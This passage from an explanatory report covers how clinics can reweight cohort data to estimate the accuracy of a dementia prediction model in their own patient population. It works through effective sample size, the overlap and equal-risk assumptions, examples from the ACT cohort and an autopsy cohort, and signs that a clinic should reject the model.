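For example, suppose that 20% of the people with dementia in the training cohort have little schooling, compared with 50% of those in the target population. Participants with little schooling each get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. If the model's sensitivity is 70% in the first group and 90% in the second, the estimate changes as follows:

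in the cohort: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90% = 86%

in the target population: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80%

The new estimate is less precise, because it depends heavily on a minority of participants. The effective sample size shows by how much:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

For 1,000 cases, the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5 = 640, so the cohort provides about as much information as 640 cases drawn directly from the target population.

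#### The assumptions

The example assumes the clinic knows how much schooling its patients with dementia have, which it can't know without diagnoses. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, show that a clinic can still estimate a model's average error from its patients' features alone, even if the model is incorrect. This requires that people with the same features have the same risk in the clinic and the cohort, and that every kind of patient at the clinic has some chance of appearing in the cohort, a condition called overlap or positivity.

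In a simulation used to test the method, errors grew with one feature, and people with high values of that feature were rarer in the training data than in the target population. The average squared error was 22.5 in the training population but 45.8 in the target population. The reweighted estimate of the target figure, averaged over 10,000 runs, was also 45.8. Because the simulation was designed to meet both of the method's conditions, it shows how far off an estimate can be without weights, but not how well the weights would work for dementia.

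Steingrimsson and colleagues also used the weights to train a model. This reduced the error in the target population from 66.3 to 58.0 when the model had the wrong form, but raised it slightly, from 45.8 to 46.2, when the form was right. Reweighted training is therefore most useful for simple models that can't fit every kind of patient equally well.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) combines several cohorts to estimate sensitivity, specificity and AUC. Some of its estimates are "doubly robust", meaning they are accurate if either the weights or a separate model of the outcome is right. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that weighting alone can give poor estimates when the weights are badly estimated.

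Both conditions are hard to meet with research-centre data. Weighting can't make up for patients whom a centre never enrolled, such as people in Wisconsin who don't speak English. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes overlap as a requirement for every combination of features, which is much harder to meet than overlap on each feature separately. A cohort may include people who have had strokes and people over 85, but hardly anyone over 85 who has had a stroke.

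The equal-risk condition fails if enrolment depended on dementia itself, because r(x) then differs from 1. To satisfy it, analysts would need to measure everything that affected both enrolment and the risk of dementia, including things clinics rarely record, such as how worried a person was about their memory. Chan and colleagues doubt that NACC meets these conditions in comparisons with national surveys, and they add that current methods typically ignore changes in the two populations over time. A clinic's records usually contain fewer of the relevant features than a national survey does, so there is even more reason to doubt that the conditions hold in comparisons with a clinic.

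#### What happens to the weights in practice

Very large weights are a sign of poor overlap. *Transporting*, a guide to these methods, recommends inspecting the size and spread of the weights. *Loneliness, cerebrovascular and Alzheimer's disease pathology, and cognition* reweighted 680 autopsied people to resemble Americans aged 65 or older. The weights ranged from 0.001 to 38.9, and their mean of 1.3 and standard deviation of 4.4 imply an effective sample size of only about 55. Reweighting lowered the share of people with a moderate or high likelihood of Alzheimer's pathology from 56% to 15%. A decrease is plausible because the autopsy group was older than the target population, but the 15% figure depends on a small number of people.

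Weighting made less difference in the Adult Changes in Thought (ACT) cohort, which was used to develop eRADAR. *How Generalizable Are Findings from a Community-Based Prospective Cohort Study?* (Gibbons, Mobley and colleagues, 2024) used a US government health survey to reweight ACT participants to resemble all older adults in the Seattle area.

| Estimate | ACT participants | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
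| History of cataract | 48.6% | 51.8% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| Hazard ratio for Alzheimer's disease after a recent diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | 1.32 (0.87–2.00) | 1.84 (0.34–4.29) |

Most associations changed little. The hazard ratio in the table rose, but its confidence interval became about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale, so the weighted result is compatible with either a large increase or a large decrease in risk. ACT was also much easier to correct by weighting than NACC would be, because ACT's researchers drew random samples of a health plan's members without dementia, according to *Cumulative Anticholinergic Exposure and Change in Gait Speed and Grip Strength*. The results therefore give little reason to expect that weights would work as well for volunteers at research centres. Gibbons and colleagues also studied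 disease rates and associations, not the accuracy of a prediction model.

If a clinic doubts that people with the same features have the same risk in both places, it can calculate a range of estimates instead of one. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) describes a method that, for a yes-or-no outcome, multiplies everyone's odds of disease by the same factor. Analysts choose the range of factors from the prevalences they consider plausible. The practices might try every factor that gives a prevalence between 3% and 8%. If the model looks useful at one end of that range and harmful at the other, they can't rely on the reweighted estimate. Even a reassuring range doesn't account for the factor differing between groups, so reweighting is best used to decide whether a local test is worth doing.

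### Signs that a clinic should not use the model

Some results should lead a clinic to reject a model, or at least to stop trying to recalibrate it.

| Finding | Why recalibration won't solve it |
|---|---|
| Many patients lack an important input, or have it only because a doctor already suspected dementia | Rescaling the predictions can't supply the information |
| The AUC is no higher than that of age alone or a brief memory test | Adjusting the intercept and slope leaves the ranking unchanged |
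| The calibration slope is close to zero | Higher predictions hardly go with more dementia, so the corrected risks would all be similar |
| After recalibration, net benefit is still below that of a simpler policy | Doctors would make better decisions without the model |
| The model misses far more cases in one group of patients | A lower threshold for that group would find more cases, but at the cost of more false alarms |
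| The developer updates the model without telling its users | The test results apply only to the version tested |

A test can also include too few patients to show whether the model is good enough. If the practices need a sensitivity of at least 85% and the interval around their estimate runs from 74% to 97%, the true sensitivity could be above or below what they need. Until the practices have examined more patients, doctors should keep deciding whom to assess as they did before, and should not refuse to assess someone who is worried about their memory because the model predicts a low risk.
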